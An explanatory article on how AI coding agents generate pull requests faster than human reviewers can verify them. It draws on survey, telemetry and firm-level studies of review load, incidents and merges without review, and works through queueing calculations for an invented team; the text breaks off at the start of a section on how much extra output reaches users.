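# When AI produces work faster than an organization can check it

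## What verification means and why AI output strains it

Verification is any activity that gives grounds for believing a piece of work is correct and wanted. Reading a colleague's code is verification, and so is running an automated test on it. For most of the history of software, the amount of checking a team had to do grew roughly in step with the number of people writing code. AI systems have changed this because they can produce finished-looking work in minutes, while the person responsible for it needs about as long as before to decide whether to trust it. Most of the evidence on this problem comes from software, but people who receive AI-written vulnerability reports (claims that a program has a security hole) or mathematical proofs face it too.

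"Correct" and "wanted" are separate tests. A change can do exactly what its author meant it to do and still be something nobody needed.

### One change, from request to revert

Suppose an online shop keeps accepting discount codes after they expire. Someone at the shop files an issue, an entry in the shared list where developers describe tasks and discuss what each one requires. An issue that states precisely what the finished work must do can serve as a specification, which the team can test the result against. Many issues are vaguer, including this one, which reads "reject expired codes".

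From here the change follows the usual path on GitHub, the largest site for hosting code. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a study of more than 100,000 developers, describes this path. A developer takes the issue and opens a branch, a separate line of the codebase where she can work without disturbing anyone else. She records her new code in commits, bundles of related edits with a short description. The team can undo any commit later.

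She also writes an automated test, a small program that runs the new code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Her test submits a code that expired last week and checks that the shop rejects it. Many teams keep a server that reruns all their tests whenever someone proposes a change, a practice called continuous integration. The tests take almost no effort to repeat, but they cover only the cases somebody thought of.

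When the tests pass, she submits a pull request, which is a proposed change to the shared codebase for others to check before it becomes part of the product. (Meta's engineers call this a diff, a word that elsewhere usually means the display of added and removed lines that a reviewer reads.) Another developer reads the change, asks questions, may request alterations, and approves it. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026) describes this kind of human review as informal, lightweight and asynchronous. Asynchronous means that the reviewer reads the request when he has time, possibly days later, so unread requests can pile up without anyone intending it.

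After approval, someone merges the branch, which adds its changes to the main version of the code. A release then packages the main version under a version number and delivers it to users. Some teams release many times a day and others a few times a year.

Now suppose the new code has a fault. It compares expiry dates with midnight in London, so customers in California lose their discount in the afternoon of its last day. The test could not have exposed this, because a week-old code has expired in every time zone. A reviewer might have asked which midnight the shop meant, but nobody did, and customers complain. The team reverts the change by merging a new one that undoes it, then releases again. For a discount code, that is an easy repair. If the fault had charged customers twice, a revert would have prevented further double charges but would not have returned anyone's money.

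### What reviewers are supposed to deliver

Code review began with a formal procedure, set out by the software engineer Michael Fagan in 1976, in which a group met to go through code line by line. It found defects, but it was slow and hard to schedule, and many companies moved to the lighter kind of review described above. To find out what the lighter kind achieves, Bacchelli and Bird, in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, observed and interviewed 17 Microsoft developers and testers, surveyed 873 programmers and 165 managers, and sorted 570 review comments by subject. The study was published in 2013, long before coding agents, so it is a useful record of what review did when people wrote all the code.

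Among programmers, 44% ranked finding defects as their main reason for reviewing code. Another 39% put code improvement first, meaning readability, consistency and the removal of dead code. But only 14% of review comments concerned defects, compared with 29% for improvements. Of the 78 comments about defects, 65 dealt with logical slips such as a wrong condition, and five with security. Comment counts are a crude measure, since one comment about a security hole can matter more than many about variable names. The interviews were consistent with the counts, though, as developers complained that reviewers looked for whatever was easy to spot.

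This seems to be because finding a serious fault requires understanding the change, which takes the most effort. Reviewers at Microsoft said the hardest part was working out why the author had made the change. In the survey, 91% said unfamiliar files took them longer to review, and 82% said reviewers who knew the files gave different feedback, mostly deeper and more detailed.

The second purpose of review, confirming intent, also requires understanding. A reviewer has to judge whether the change does what the person who requested it had in mind, and whether it was worth making. In the discount example, the code and its test agreed, but the request had never specified whose midnight counted.

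Review also spreads knowledge. Few programmers ranked this first (8% chose knowledge transfer, 9% team awareness and 6% shared ownership of the code), yet all but one of the people Bacchelli and Bird interviewed brought up learning unprompted. One manager valued review for grooming "backup developers" in areas that only one or two experts understood. A team needs these backups when a system fails while its author is on holiday.

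Finally, review assigns responsibility. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) lists accountability as one of five roles of a pull request, which records who proposed a change and who approved it. Engineers interviewed for *Engagement in Code Review* (2025) described accountability in peer review as shared by the team, but when a language model was the reviewer, they felt answerable only to their own standards. That difference would remain even if the model found every bug a colleague would have found.

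### Why review kept pace, and what agents changed

In *Agentic Code Review*, the software engineer Osmani (2026) argues that code review kept up with code writing by luck, because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it. If a change takes a day to write and an hour to read, a team can check every change with a modest share of its time. Review capacity also grew with the amount of code, because the same people wrote and reviewed it, so each new hire added both pull requests and time to read them.

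GitHub Copilot, the first widely used AI coding tool, left this mostly intact when it launched in 2022. It suggested the next piece of code while a person typed. Coding agents are language models that can also edit files, run commands and test their own work. Some work alongside a developer in real time. Others take a task described in plain language and complete a whole pull request on their own. Demirer and colleagues treat this second kind as automating the production of whole pull requests, though a person must still review each one before it can be merged.

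One developer can now generate more code than several colleagues can read. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites one practitioner's report that a week's commits had grown from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000. Osmani describes a solo developer, Kun Chen, who runs 20 to 30 agents in parallel, ships around 40 pull requests a day, and has largely stopped reading the code. In such cases, the capacity to write code no longer grows together with the human capacity to read it, because another agent adds output but no human hours.

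Agents drafted 110 million pull requests on GitHub in September 2026, according to the company's annual report, *Octoverse* (2026). That was more than 40% of the month's total, up from 17% in March. GitHub treats the share as a minimum because it can count only the agents it detects, according to Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) cautions that the figures don't show whether the resulting software is good or useful.

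Agents' requests seem to have added to other work rather than replaced it. GitHub put September's count at about six times March's, which implies that requests with no detected agent also rose, from roughly 90 million in March to perhaps 160 million in September. Some of those will be undetected agent work. Rojas reports that 87% of agents' requests touch more than one file, compared with 79% of the rest.

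AI output strains verification not only through its volume but also because the reasoning behind it is often missing. When a colleague writes a change, she knows why she wrote it that way and the reviewer can ask her. An agent may have weighed alternatives too, but as Osmani points out, developers usually discard that reasoning once the code exists, so the reviewer has to reconstruct the purpose. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a study of how people review AI-written pull requests, missing intent and context was one of the main themes. Reviewers also asked for evidence that the code worked and for a named human owner. Familiarity with the author also helps less with AI output. Over the years, a reviewer learns that one colleague is careful with databases but often gets dates wrong, whereas a language model's strengths are uneven and harder to learn.

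Osmani thinks better tools can fix much of this, for instance by having the agent log what it was trying to do and what it ruled out. That would help a reviewer follow the code but not judge whether the task was the right one, because the log records only how the agent carried out its instructions.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 69% of the developers who answered agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agent-written code. People disagree about whether developers should still try to read every line, and *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can serve every goal of review at lower cost.

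### Four quantities and an invented team

A manager who wants to know whether checking is keeping up needs a few quantities.

Verification capacity is the number of hours of competent human checking that an organization can supply in a week. Competence depends partly on familiarity with the work being checked. Given what the Microsoft reviewers reported about unfamiliar files, an hour from someone who has never seen the payment system adds little capacity for checking changes to it.

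Review load is the hours of checking that incoming work needs, divided by verification capacity. When it rises above 1, the team no longer has time to check everything, so some changes must wait, be checked hurriedly, or be accepted unread.

The detection rate of a check, whether a test or a human reader, is the share of faulty changes it catches among those it examines. A check that catches 90% of the faulty changes it examines, but examines only half of all changes, will stop about 45% of all faulty changes. Detection rates are hard to measure because a team can count the faults it caught but learns about the others late or never.

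An escaped defect is a fault that passes every check made before release. The discount code's time-zone error was one.

A hypothetical small software team can show how these fit together. Its numbers are invented and round, and they stay fixed so that we can compare different ways of checking.

| Quantity | Example team |
|---|---|
| Pull requests per week | 40 |
| Time to review each one fully | 1 hour |
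| Verification capacity | 50 hours per week |
| Share of changes that are faulty | 10% |
| Detection rate of a full human reading | 60% |

The 10% refers to changes that are still faulty when they reach the reviewer, after any automated tests the team runs. Each faulty change counts as one defect.

The team's review load is the number of pull requests times the hours each one needs, divided by capacity:

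40 × 1 ÷ 50 = 0.8

So the team can read everything. Of its 40 weekly changes, 4 are faulty on average. A full reading catches 60% of those, or 2.4, and the rest escape:

40 × 0.10 × (1 − 0.60) = 1.6 escaped defects per week

The figure of 1.6 faults a week is an average, and a real week might bring none or four. Over a year, about 83 faults reach users even though the team reads every line it ships. Human review has never caught every fault, so any alternative should be compared with a rate of 1.6 a week rather than zero.

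The calculation treats all faults as equally bad, though a leaked password is worse than a misplaced button. It also ignores what a reviewer learns and the value of having someone who can answer for the change. Two ways of checking could therefore miss the same number of defects but leave the team in quite different positions a year later.

At a load of 0.8, the team has ten spare review hours each week. Ten more pull requests of the usual size, an increase in output of only 25%, would use them up.

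## Measuring the gap between output and review

The example team's load of 0.8 was easy to work out because its numbers are invented. A real team has to collect its own numbers, and its existing tools record only some of them. GitHub logs when someone opened a pull request, how many lines it changes and who approved it, but not how long the reviewer spent reading or whether the change later broke something.

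Development tools automatically collect activity records, usually called telemetry. Several companies sell software that gathers these records and charts them for managers. One of them, Jellyfish, combines records from AI coding tools, code platforms and task trackers, according to its *What Data from 20 Million Pull Requests Reveal About AI Transformation*. Much of the published evidence comes from these companies, which can pool their customers' data. The other main source is surveys, which can cover things that no tool logs. For example, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), which had 2,590 respondents, asked whether reviewers find the volume of requests hard to handle.

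### What to count

Seven measures cover most of what a manager needs.

| Measure | How to count it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests opened | All requests submitted in a week, including those nobody merges | Size: a team that splits its changes looks busier |
| Size | Lines added and removed in the median request | Difficulty: generated files add lines that nobody needs to read |
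| Wait for first review | Time from opening to a person's first comment or approval | Requests still waiting, which have no end time yet |
| Active review time | Hours people spend reading and discussing | Haste, which looks like efficiency |
| Share merged unreviewed | Merges without approval from a second person, divided by all merges | Approvals given without reading |
| Reverts | Merged changes that a later change undoes | Faults that someone repairs with a new fix, or that nobody has found |
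| Incidents | Failures in the running service that someone has to deal with | Small faults, and failures that nobody traces to a change |

Active review time is the hardest of these to measure, and review load depends on it. A tool can show that a reviewer approved a request three hours after opening it, but he may have spent only ten minutes of that time reading. The simplest remedy is to ask reviewers to record their minutes on a sample of changes for a couple of weeks.

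Even accurate timings mislead once a team is overloaded. Suppose the example team's requests rise from 40 to 60 a week and each still needs an hour. The load is then 60 × 1 ÷ 50 = 1.2. But if the reviewers get through all 60 requests in their 50 hours, they must average 50 minutes each. A manager who multiplies 60 requests by the measured 50 minutes gets 50 hours and a load of 1.0. She would also get 1.0 if they got through 80 requests, because the average review would be shorter still. To see the overload, she has to use the time a full reading takes, measured either before the rush or on changes she asks someone to read in full.

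The average wait for first review can mislead in a similar way. If a dashboard counts only requests that have already had a review, it omits the worst cases until someone reviews them. A separate count of open requests more than a week old will include them.

The measured gap also depends on whether a team counts the requests it opens or only those it merges. LinearB, which sells tools for measuring and automating the handling of pull requests, analyzed 8.1 million of them in a 2026 report and found that teams merged 32.7% of AI-generated requests within 30 days, compared with 84.4% of manual ones. At those rates, ten merged changes require about 31 AI requests or 12 manual ones. LinearB has an interest in showing that AI work gets stuck, and an unmerged request isn't necessarily a failure, since a developer might have three agents attempt the same task and keep the best result. Still, anyone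 who read the discarded attempts used review time on them. If the example team's agents opened ten more requests a week, reviewing them all would use up the team's spare hours and result in about three merges.

A single average for the share of changes merged without review can be badly misleading. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) followed open-source repositories for AI research from early 2024 to mid-2026. Throughout that period, about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use received a review, and the rate for AI requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. But when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, so that prolific accounts no longer dominated, the gap disappeared. Much of it came from "fleet operators", accounts that submit large numbers of requests through automation, whose review rate fell below 30%. A manager who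 finds a similar gap should therefore check whose changes are being merged without review before writing a rule for everyone.

In the same study, the review rate held steady at 80% while the median regular contributor submitted 183% more code. Comments per thousand lines fell by roughly half, for both AI and non-AI requests. Some of that drop may be harmless, since routine code needs few comments, but the review rate alone would not have revealed it.

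### What DORA's surveys found

DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment) is a research group that grew out of an annual survey of software teams and joined Google Cloud in 2018. Google has a commercial interest in AI coding tools because it sells them, though DORA has published unfavorable results about them. DORA's measures are the ones most software managers know.

DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) divides delivery performance into throughput and instability. Throughput covers how long a change takes to reach users after a developer commits it, how often the team releases, and how quickly it recovers from a failed release. Instability covers how often a release needs immediate repair and what share of releases are unplanned responses to an incident. The report counts review time only as part of the time a change takes to reach users.

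Nearly 5,000 technology professionals answered the survey between 13 June and 21 July 2025. DORA measured AI adoption by asking how much they relied on AI at work, how much they trusted its output, and how often they turned to it when they had a problem to solve. It then estimated how outcomes differed between people with similar traits and working conditions but different levels of adoption. People with higher adoption reported higher throughput, better code quality and greater personal effectiveness, but also higher instability. The effects were modest, at no more than about 0.2 standard deviations.

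DORA's 2024 research associated each 25% increase in AI adoption with an estimated 1.5% reduction in throughput and a 7.2% increase in instability. The throughput result reversed in 2025, but higher adoption was associated with more instability in both years. DORA redesigned its measure of adoption in 2025 and reported the effects on a different scale, so the results can't show whether the instability effect grew or shrank. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget he was not surprised that throughput improved first, because teams are always under pressure to move faster and stability comes second.

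DORA found no evidence that instability did less damage where AI adoption was high. Unstable delivery was still associated with worse product performance and more burnout. This weakens the case some managers may make for accepting more failed releases if the team can also repair them faster. Speed also doesn't require instability, since nearly 40% of respondents belonged to two groups that DORA describes as combining strong delivery with stable systems.

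These findings all rest on what people reported about their own work at one point in time. DORA itself cites an experiment by METR, an independent AI evaluator, in which AI tools slowed developers by 19% while the developers believed they had become 20% more efficient. The tools in that experiment were far weaker than today's agents, but the developers' misjudgement is still a good reason to distrust self-reported productivity. The instability result is harder to dismiss for this reason. Trust in AI was part of the adoption score, so enthusiasts would score high on adoption, and they might also rate everything around them generously, which would make instability look lower.

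DORA (2026) followed this with a report on the return on investment from AI, which predicts a "J-curve" in which a team's performance dips before it improves. Part of the dip comes from what DORA calls the verification tax, the extra effort of checking AI output. According to RDEL's *How can engineering leaders calculate the return on their AI investments*, the report combines the 2025 findings with a financial framework from Google Cloud, so it adds little new evidence on whether AI makes releases less stable. Its worked example gives a 39% return and a payback period of about eight months, but InfoQ (2026) quotes DORA's warning to treat such results as "a high-uncertainty estimate". In July 2026, DORA still listed this as its latest report.

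The calculator can be useful for testing assumptions. *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (7ynk3r, 2026) reports that, in the calculator's model, the share of releases that fail rises from 5% to 6% after adoption. At those rates, a team that goes from 100 releases a month to 125 would see its failed releases rise from 5 to 7.5, an increase of 50%. A manager who tracks only the failure rate will underestimate how much more repair work her team is doing.

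DORA advises teams to compare an application with its own past rather than with other companies' applications, so a team should start recording measurements before it expands its use of agents. Many teams have already expanded without doing this, but they can reconstruct pull request counts, sizes and waiting times from their GitHub history.

### Faros and the figures that DORA did not publish

Faros AI, a company that sells engineering analytics, found that AI adoption brought 98% more merged pull requests and 91% longer reviews. Dubach reports that Faros published these figures in 2025, using telemetry from more than 10,000 developers in 1,255 teams. Many articles wrongly attribute them to DORA, probably because Faros also tracked DORA's delivery measures, which it found had stayed flat.

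In the 2025 results, teams with high AI adoption also completed 21% more tasks, their pull requests were 154% larger, and bugs rose 9%. If the increases in the number and size of pull requests applied to the same teams, those teams were submitting about five times as much code (1.98 × 2.54) to complete a fifth more tasks. This estimate is rough because averages from different teams don't multiply exactly, but reviewers had much more to read for each finished task.

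Faros's 2026 telemetry, which covers 22,000 developers, shows a much larger change, with median time in review rising 441%. NetForemost's *The bottleneck didn't disappear. It just changed its address* (2026) repeats that figure along with an 861% increase in code churn (code that developers rewrite or delete soon after adding it). A 441% rise makes the median review 5.4 times as long. Most teams could tolerate an increase from one hour to about five and a half, but an increase from two days to nearly eleven would be much harder to manage.

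Faros also reported that merges without any review rose 31.3%. This is an increase over an earlier level, though people sometimes repeat it as the share of changes that now go in unreviewed. If the figure refers to the share of merges, the same rise would take a team from 4% of changes merged unreviewed to a little over 5%, or from 40% to about 53%.

Another set of figures seems to be misattributed in the same way. 7ynk3r attributes to DORA's 2026 report a 242% rise in incidents per pull request and a rise of nearly 60% in monthly incidents. DORA's evidence comes from a survey, which is an unlikely source for incidents per pull request. The figures almost certainly come from Faros, which published its telemetry at about the same time.

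They are also hard to reconcile with each other. If incidents per request were 3.42 times as high and total incidents only 1.6 times as high, the number of requests must have fallen by more than half, yet every dataset in this area shows requests rising. The 242% increase probably describes an average or typical team rather than the total. For example, two teams might each have one incident a month. The larger team goes from 100 requests to 200 and still has one incident, so its rate halves. The smaller team goes from 10 requests to 5 and has two incidents, so its rate quadruples. The average change is a 125% increase. But across both teams, incidents rise from 2 to 3 while requests rise from 110 to 205, so the combined rate falls by about 20%. The rise of nearly 60% in monthly incidents is therefore the safer figure to quote.

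Faros AI benefits when managers conclude that they can't see how AI is affecting their teams. Its *How to use DORA's AI ROI calculator* encourages managers to test DORA's assumptions against Faros's data before taking numbers to their finance department. Faros's telemetry may still be accurate, but the company chooses which comparisons to publish, and outsiders can't rerun them.

Data from CircleCI, which sells continuous integration, suggests a similar bottleneck. The company examined 28 million workflows, or automated runs that build and test code. An article from O'Reilly, a technology publisher, reports that CircleCI found heavy activity on developers' separate branches but flat or declining throughput on the main version. The article also describes a June 2026 talk by Fiona Fung, a director of engineering for Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. She said writing code rarely slowed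 her team down any more, and that verification, code review and security had become the bottlenecks.

### Comparing firms before and after they adopt agents

The vendors' figures mostly compare heavy AI users with light ones, and those groups may differ in other ways. A team with a tight deadline might use more agents and also break more things. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, try to avoid this problem by using the dates when different firms adopted AI tools.

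Their method, staggered difference-in-differences, compares firms that adopted coding agents at different times. If one firm adopts them in March and another in September, the second firm's change between those months is an estimate of how the first would have changed without agents. Subtracting it from the first firm's change gives an estimate of the agents' effect. Repeating this across hundreds of firms averages out many of their peculiarities. The estimate is right only if the firms would otherwise have followed similar paths. Chen and Stratton argue that adoption dates depend largely on how long legal approval, security checks and small trials take, which has little to do with how fast a firm is growing. That's plausible, though a firm that hurries through approval may also be reorganizing its engineering in other ways.

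The August 2026 version of the paper uses Jellyfish data on about 700,000 workers at 718 firms, with records of code, tasks and calendar events from January 2021 to March 2026. After firms adopted agents, lines of code rose 30%, commits 20% and pull requests 23%. Earlier code-suggestion assistants had much smaller effects, of which only a 9% rise in commits was statistically significant.

Finished work rose far less. Chen and Stratton measured it by counting resolved issues in Jira, a widely used task tracker, because firms usually close an issue once its code is in use. They found no significant increase after agents arrived and could rule out one larger than 12%. To check whether issues had become bigger, they trained a model to predict how long an engineer would need for each one, and the average predicted time hadn't changed. Demirer and colleagues found a similar gap between code and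 product in their study of developers, where the number of new apps rose moderately but total app usage did not rise.

Chen and Stratton revised the paper on 14 November 2026, using data up to August and a somewhat different set of 655 firms. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) reports the new results. Pull requests rose 35.7% and resolved issues rose 13.7%, though the increase in issues was only borderline significant. The August version had ruled out a 12% increase in resolved issues, and the new estimate is higher than that. The change could be because agents improved over the extra months and more firms had time to learn to use them, but it is also a reason not to rely too heavily on any one of these percentages.

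The revision gives the most detailed account so far of how review changed. The time from submitting a request to its approval rose 56.1%. Requests waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer, and once a review had begun it took 58.5% longer. Comments per change rose 38.6%. Firms also put an estimated 22.7% less labour into coding and 43.4% more into review. Although 79.1% of the firms had adopted AI review tools, people still did most of the reviewing. In 82.8% of reviews, the reviewer already knew the code.

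Woodruff had written that week that most teams faced with large amounts of AI code approve it without reading it properly. He withdrew this claim after seeing the revision, and now thinks the typical firm reads more carefully. The rise in comments supports his new view more than the labour figures do. If requests rose 35.7% and review labour rose 43.4%, labour per request rose by only about 6%. Most of the 58.5% increase in review duration may therefore be time the request spent waiting for its author or reviewer between rounds of comments.

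A 43.4% increase would raise the example team's weekly review from 40 hours to about 57, but the team has only 50 hours for it. The firms in the study seem to have taken the extra hours from coding, which agents had made faster. This is probably the most natural response to a review shortage, but it only works while the people who used to write the code know it well enough to check it.

The number of bug reports per developer did not change significantly, though the estimate was a slight decrease. Woodruff concludes that reviewers were catching the additional faults and sending them back. This is consistent with the August paper, which reports that a larger share of code updates needed revision after firms adopted agents. However, the revision has no data on incidents. In one of Chen and Stratton's 21 interviews, an engineer described outages from AI-generated commits and said the company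 then began requiring a senior engineer to approve all AI-generated code.

Jellyfish has the same commercial interest as the other analytics vendors, but it had less influence over these results because the research agreement let it review the manuscript only for confidential information. Its own summary of an early version, which covered 100,000 engineers at 500 companies, was more positive than the later findings. Jellyfish wrote that pull requests were moving through its customers' pipelines faster, and it encouraged companies to take more risk by using AI for more important work. Chen and Stratton have since found that approval takes longer.

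The revised paper ends with two projections to 2031. If review continues at its current pace, software output rises 57.8% and then levels off. If review speeds up as quickly as coding does, output rises 341.4%, leaving firms with about 2.8 times the output of the slower case. Both projections come from an economic model, and nobody knows how capable agents will be in five years, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. But Woodruff is right to worry about what executives will do with them. A firm can shorten its approval times by making smaller changes and improving its tests, or by letting people approve work they haven't read, and a chart of approval times wouldn't show which it had done.

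### Why incidents soar in one dataset while bug reports stay flat

Faros's telemetry suggests that incidents rise sharply with AI use, but the firms Chen and Stratton studied file no more bug reports than before. The results differ partly because an incident is a failure in the running service, while a bug report is an entry that someone decided to make in Jira. When a release takes a website down, engineers may restore it within the hour, log the event in a separate incident system and never file a bug. Incidents could then rise while bug reports stayed level. DORA's survey results are closer to Faros's, and its instability measure also concerns failed releases.

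Faros's most dramatic figure is per pull request and Chen and Stratton's is per developer, but converting one to the other makes the remaining conflict worse. If each developer submits 35.7% more pull requests and the number of bug reports per developer stays the same, bug reports per request have fallen by about a quarter (1 ÷ 1.357 = 0.74).

The choice of comparison probably explains more. Faros compares high AI adoption with low. Chen and Stratton estimate the effect of a whole firm adopting a tool, which averages heavy users with developers who barely use it. They give this as a likely reason why the productivity gains they find are smaller than other researchers'. If heavy use causes faults, the same averaging would make the increase in faults harder to detect. But their method removes trends that affect all firms, which a simple comparison of high and low adoption does not. Teams that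 were already growing quickly, with more customers and more systems that could fail, might have had more incidents even without AI.

Differences between the firms are a weaker explanation. Woodruff suspects that companies that pay for engineering analytics are more disciplined than most. He may well be right, but Faros's customers pay for it too, so his point is a better reason to doubt that either dataset represents ordinary companies.

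I would trust Chen and Stratton on the narrower question of whether adopting agents has led the average firm to file more bugs, because their comparison is stronger.

It is still unclear whether agents cause more outages, but a rise of nearly 60% in monthly incidents is large enough that a flat bug count shouldn't reassure a manager.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied a single firm that told its developers to double their output with AI. They did so in ten months, by which time each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests. Automated review came to cover more requests than human review did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. In Chen and Stratton's firms, by contrast, comments increased. Yet reverts and fixes after merging stayed flat here too. Perhaps the automated reviewers made up for the lost human attention, or perhaps the extra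 faults had not surfaced yet. Reverts could stay flat in either case, so a manager can't use them to judge whether her team's reviews are still good.

On a small team, it is also hard to tell a real change in the number of faults from chance. The example team lets through 1.6 faults a week, or about 21 in a 13-week quarter. If its output rose 25% with everything else unchanged, it would let through 26. But a quarterly count of that size typically varies by four or five in either direction by chance, so one bad quarter would be weak evidence of a change. Even if the team learned of every fault, it would need roughly 90 weeks of records before the increase and another 90 after it to distinguish the two rates with reasonable confidence. By contrast, the number of requests waiting more than a week and the share merged unreviewed can change noticeably within a month.

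## Calculating when a review queue stops keeping up

The example team has 50 hours to read 40 changes a week, but some changes will still wait, because two authors might submit in the same hour or one review might take three hours instead of one. A manager can use queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, to estimate how long the waits will be and how fast they grow as spare hours shrink.

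### From open requests to waiting time

The most useful result is Little's law, which John Little proved in 1961:

L = λW

Here L is the average number of open requests, λ (lambda) is the average number that arrive each week, and W is the average time in weeks from a request's arrival to the end of its review. A manager who knows two of these can work out the third. Suppose a team receives an average of 40 requests a week and has 16 open on average. W is then 16 ÷ 40 = 0.4 weeks, or two working days.

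The proof uses total waiting time. An average of 16 open requests over four weeks adds up to 64 request-weeks of waiting, and dividing that among 160 requests gives 0.4 weeks each. Little (2011) explains in *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* that while a request is in the queue, it adds to both the count of open requests and its own waiting time, so both averages come from the same total.

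The law therefore needs very few assumptions. It holds even when requests arrive in bunches, the arrival rate changes during the month, or reviewers take the newest request first. It also holds for any subset of requests, so a manager can compare agents' changes with everyone else's. Because it uses a count of open requests, it includes those that nobody has reviewed yet. But if many requests are still open when the period ends, the result for those requests covers only the time they have waited so far.

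Little points out that the law measures what has already happened. Forecasting the effect of higher output requires a model of how arrivals and reviews vary.

### Why waits lengthen before the hours run out

The simplest such model has a single reviewer and gives the average time from arrival to the end of the review as

W = 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals)

with both quantities in changes per week. The example team can review 50 changes a week, because each takes an hour.

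| Arrivals per week | Review load | Average time per change | Average number open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.80 | 0.1 week | 4 |
| 45 | 0.90 | 0.2 week | 9 |
| 48 | 0.96 | 0.5 week | 24 |
| 49 | 0.98 | 1 week | 49 |

Increasing output by 20%, from 40 changes to 48, makes the average time five times as long, from half a working day to two and a half days. This happens because a team needs spare hours to recover from a busy spell. If ten extra changes arrive at once, a team with ten spare hours a week clears them in a week. A team with two spare hours a week takes five weeks, and another busy spell will probably come before it has finished.

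The formula assumes that changes arrive independently of one another at a steady average rate, and that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few very long ones. It also assumes that nobody withdraws a change, and it counts a change that comes back for a second reading as a new arrival. It treats the team's 50 hours as one reviewer who never sits idle while a change is waiting. Dividing those hours among several people, as real teams do, changes the result less than one might expect. For five interchangeable reviewers with ten hours each, the standard formula for several reviewers gives about 0.16 weeks at 40 arrivals and 0.55 weeks at 48.

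The assumption about independent arrivals is the least realistic for agents, since a developer who starts several of them together may get several changes back together. An approximation that the mathematician John Kingman published in 1961 allows for this. The average wait before a review begins is roughly the product of three factors, for load, unevenness and review time:

wait ≈ ρ/(1 − ρ) × (cₐ² + cₛ²)/2 × τ

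Here ρ (rho) is the load, and τ (tau) is the average time a review takes, which is 1/50 of a week for the example team. The unevenness of the gaps between arrivals is cₐ, and the unevenness of the review times is cₛ. Each is the standard deviation divided by the average, and both equal 1 under the assumptions of the simpler formula. At 40 arrivals a week, the formula gives a wait of 4 × 1 × 0.02 = 0.08 weeks. Adding 0.02 for the review itself gives 0.1 weeks, as before.

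Suppose instead that changes come in bursts of two or three on average, which raises cₐ to about 2. The middle factor becomes (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5. The average time rises to 0.22 weeks at 40 arrivals and 1.22 weeks at 48, although the amount of work submitted is the same. If arrivals and review times were perfectly regular, no change would wait until the load reached 1. A team short of review hours can therefore shorten waits considerably just by spreading its agents' submissions over the week.

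### When arrivals exceed capacity

The 35.7% rise in pull requests that Chen and Stratton found would take the example team from 40 changes a week to 54.3. The team can review only 50 a week, so the backlog would grow by 54.3 − 50 = 4.3 changes a week. The formulas for average waits would no longer apply, because waits would keep growing and have no stable average.

The backlog grows slowly enough to miss. After a 13-week quarter it has grown by about 56 changes, and a new change waits a little over a week. A team that receives 49 changes a week has about as many open on average, but its queue is stable. A manager can't tell the two teams apart from a single count of open requests, so she needs the trend in that count or the load. If the overloaded team then goes back to receiving 40 changes a week, it will take five to six weeks to clear the backlog.

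Left alone, the queue would pass 220 changes within a year. Real backlogs seldom grow like this for long, because people adapt. Authors waiting for a review may hold back their next change or stop submitting small improvements. Managers move people from coding to review, as the firms in Chen and Stratton's study did. Reviewers skim, or the team merges some changes unread.

The company in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, whose chief technology officer asked developers to double their output, did several of these at once. By April 2026 it had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review spread from about 19% of pull requests to 84%.

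These percentages understate the change because the total number of requests grew so much. Of every 100 requests at the start, about 11 had no human review. If the same baseline applies throughout, those 100 became 310, of which about 99 had no human review, a ninefold increase. Requests with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, only slightly faster than the number of reviewers grew. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three requests a month while roughly doubling the number they approved without comment. Each reviewer seems to have had a fairly fixed capacity for careful reading, and most of the extra requests did not get a careful reading.

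No backlog formed, and the share of requests merged fell only from 91% to 85%. A manager looking only at the queue would have concluded that review was keeping up.

### What skipping costs

A review queue can stay short because the team is skipping reviews. Suppose the example team's output rises tenfold, to 400 changes a week, but it can still fully read only 50. It reads 50 chosen at random and merges the other 350 unread.

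At a fault rate of 10%, 40 of the 400 changes are faulty. The random sample contains 5 of them on average, and a full reading catches 60% of those, or 3. The other 37 escape, compared with 1.6 out of 4 when the team read everything. That is about 23 times as many escaped faults for 10 times the output.

The team can read everything up to 50 changes a week, and each additional change within that limit adds 0.04 escaped defects on average. Beyond 50, each additional change adds 0.1, because the reviewers are already catching 3 defects a week and have no hours left to catch more. Reading the riskiest changes would catch more defects than picking at random, if the team can tell which changes those are.

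The team could also spread its 50 hours over all 400 changes, at seven and a half minutes each. This would find more faults than the random sample if reviewers caught more than 3 of the 40, or 7.5%. That seems achievable for obvious mistakes but much less so for faults that require understanding the change. Skimming also leaves 400 approvals in the records, which makes the shortage of review harder to see afterwards.

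Or it could refuse to merge anything unread, which would mean accepting 50 changes a week and letting 2 faults through. Merging the other 350 unread would add 315 sound changes and 35 faulty ones. That is worthwhile only if an average fault does less than nine times as much harm as an average sound change does good, which might be true for an internal dashboard but almost certainly isn't for a payment system.

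### How much of the extra output reaches users

This calculation assumes that 315 more sound changes would be worth having. The best evidence on how much extra software comes from extra code is Demirer and colleagues' May 2026 study of GitHub developers.

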